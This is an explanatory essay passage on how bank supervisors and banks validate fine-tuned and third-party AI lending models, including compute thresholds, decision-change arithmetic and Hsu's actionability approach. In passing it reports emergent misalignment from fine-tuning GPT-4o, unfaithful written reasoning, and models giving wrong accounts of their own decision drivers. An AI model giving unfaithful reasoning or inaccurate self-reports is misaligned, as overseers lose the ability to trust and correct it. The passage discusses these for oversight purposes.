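The EU has a separate test for whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider of one. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, they do if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

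Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, then

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6\,N D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{6\,N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the bank fine-tunes on 4,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 12 million tokens. If the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, the ratio is 0.0000008. To reach a third, the bank would need 5 trillion tokens, about 400,000 times as many.

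The threshold spares ordinary businesses from documenting a general-purpose model they only adjusted, which seems sensible. But it does not measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, since the examples that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o were also a tiny fraction of the data such a model learns from.

### Fine-tuning the loan model

Say the bank tests the old and new versions of its loan model on 5,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. The improvement looks small and harmless, but it doesn't reveal how many decisions changed. With only two possible answers, the versions disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of changed decisions is

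$$d = e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}} - 2\,e_{\text{both}}$$

where the first two terms are the versions' error rates and $e_{\text{both}}$ is the share of loans that both get wrong. If the new version's mistakes are all ones that the old version also made, d is 10% + 9% − 18% = 1%, or 50 loans. If the two versions never make the same mistake, d is 19%, or 950 loans. A validator who sees only the accuracy figures can't tell these cases apart, and should ask for the list of changed decisions.

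The bank also has to repeat the postcode test and any attributions, and it should check its old letters. If it told 1,000 applicants last year what changes would have led to approval, it can run the altered applications through the retrained model. If 300 of them now fail, the bank could write to those applicants or honour the old advice.

Legal requirements depend on the country. In Canada, a retrained model's new parameters should be independently reviewed, and the bank should approve the new version before using it. The bank also records the new version in its model inventory and keeps the old one for a time as a benchmark or fallback.

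In the EU, the bank would be far below the compute threshold. Whether it had made a substantial modification would depend mainly on its original plan. Retraining every year on the same kind of records, within limits the bank documented at the start, probably wouldn't be a substantial modification. Using the model to set insurance prices as well would be one, because it would change the model's purpose.

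US guidance on model risk doesn't require any of these steps for a generative model. But the reasons in the bank's refusal letters must be true of the model version that made the decision, so the bank can't assume its old list of reasons still applies.

### Models from outside suppliers

Many banks use models that someone else trains. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

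Supervisors have responded very differently. Japan's guidelines accept validation that uses the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it. A strict reading would rule out every large language model, since even the suppliers don't fully understand them. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies recommend that banks learn what they can about a supplier's model, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and document and justify any customisation. The recommendation on customisation would cover fine-tuning if the model were in scope.

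OSFI is firmer. Banks asked for a grace period to validate a supplier's update after it went live, and OSFI didn't grant one, although a bank may allow limited use before validation is complete. OSFI also made no exception for suppliers that refuse to hand over documents; the bank is responsible for getting adequate documentation. If a supplier's product runs on another company's model, the bank's review should cover that model too.

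These rules give banks a reason to insist on contracts that fix the model's version and require notice of changes. A bank can also run the same 200 applications every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. This can show that something changed, though not what the supplier changed.

The check is less sensitive if the supplier's interface returns only the word "approve" or "refuse". The bank then has to run each application many times to estimate the probability. For an applicant with a 12% chance of approval, 100 runs give a standard error of

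$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.03$$

so a fall from 12% to 9% in that applicant's chance would be hard to distinguish from luck. A shift of the same size across all 200 applications would be much easier to see.

### Hsu's case for actionability

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as acting comptroller from 2021 to 2025, thinks supervisors shouldn't ask banks to explain a language model's mechanism at all. He argues in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* that interpretability became important in bank supervision because it shows what to fix. When a conventional risk model fails, staff can trace the failure to a wrong input or a badly set parameter. Interpretability research doesn't yet let them do this reliably for language models. Hsu would therefore ask whether the bank can see enough to find the cause of a bad outcome and correct it, which he calls actionability.

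The study of Steerling's medical answers gives this view some support, because knowing which concepts were relevant did not provide a repair.

Hsu recommends reading the model's written reasoning, dividing a task into a fixed series of prompts, and keeping detailed records of what AI agents and their tools do. He gives the example of a money-laundering investigation divided into ten prompts, each with an output that staff can check. For loans, one prompt might extract the facts, another compare them with the lending policy, and a third recommend a decision. If the model misreads eight months in a job as eight years, a reviewer can see the error in the first output and rewrite that prompt.

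A series of prompts also lets the bank control what information each step receives. If the extracted facts leave out the postcode, the final step can't use it directly. The postcode could still affect the result if the first step described the same job as "stable" for one address and "temporary" for another, but the bank could test for that.

Written reasoning is less reliable. Hsu acknowledges that it can be unfaithful, and Lindsey cites reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that it is becoming less informative in their newest models. One of Hsu's ten prompts asks the model to list the five main drivers of its risk score with percentage weights. Those percentages would be the model's statements about itself, and in AlMarri and colleagues' experiment such statements were often wrong even about the direction of an effect.

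A more general objection is that outcome tests cover only the cases someone tries. If a bank tests n randomly chosen applications and finds no failures, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail as often as once in 1,000 cases, or for 1,000 in a million applicants. Even this limit holds only while new applicants resemble those in the test. Understanding a model's mechanism can point to failures that nobody has tested for, as it did with OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit. Nobody can yet do this for a model that makes loan decisions, so the objection doesn't give supervisors a better option today.

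A bank finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have, and more tests of the usual kind won't close this gap. A wrongful refusal therefore produces no visible failure to trace and fix. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse and see how many repay, at the cost of some bad loans. It could also change facts in applications that shouldn't affect the decision and check whether any refusals become approvals. A supervisor who takes Hsu's approach should ask which of these the bank does, because complaints will reveal only a few of the mistakes.
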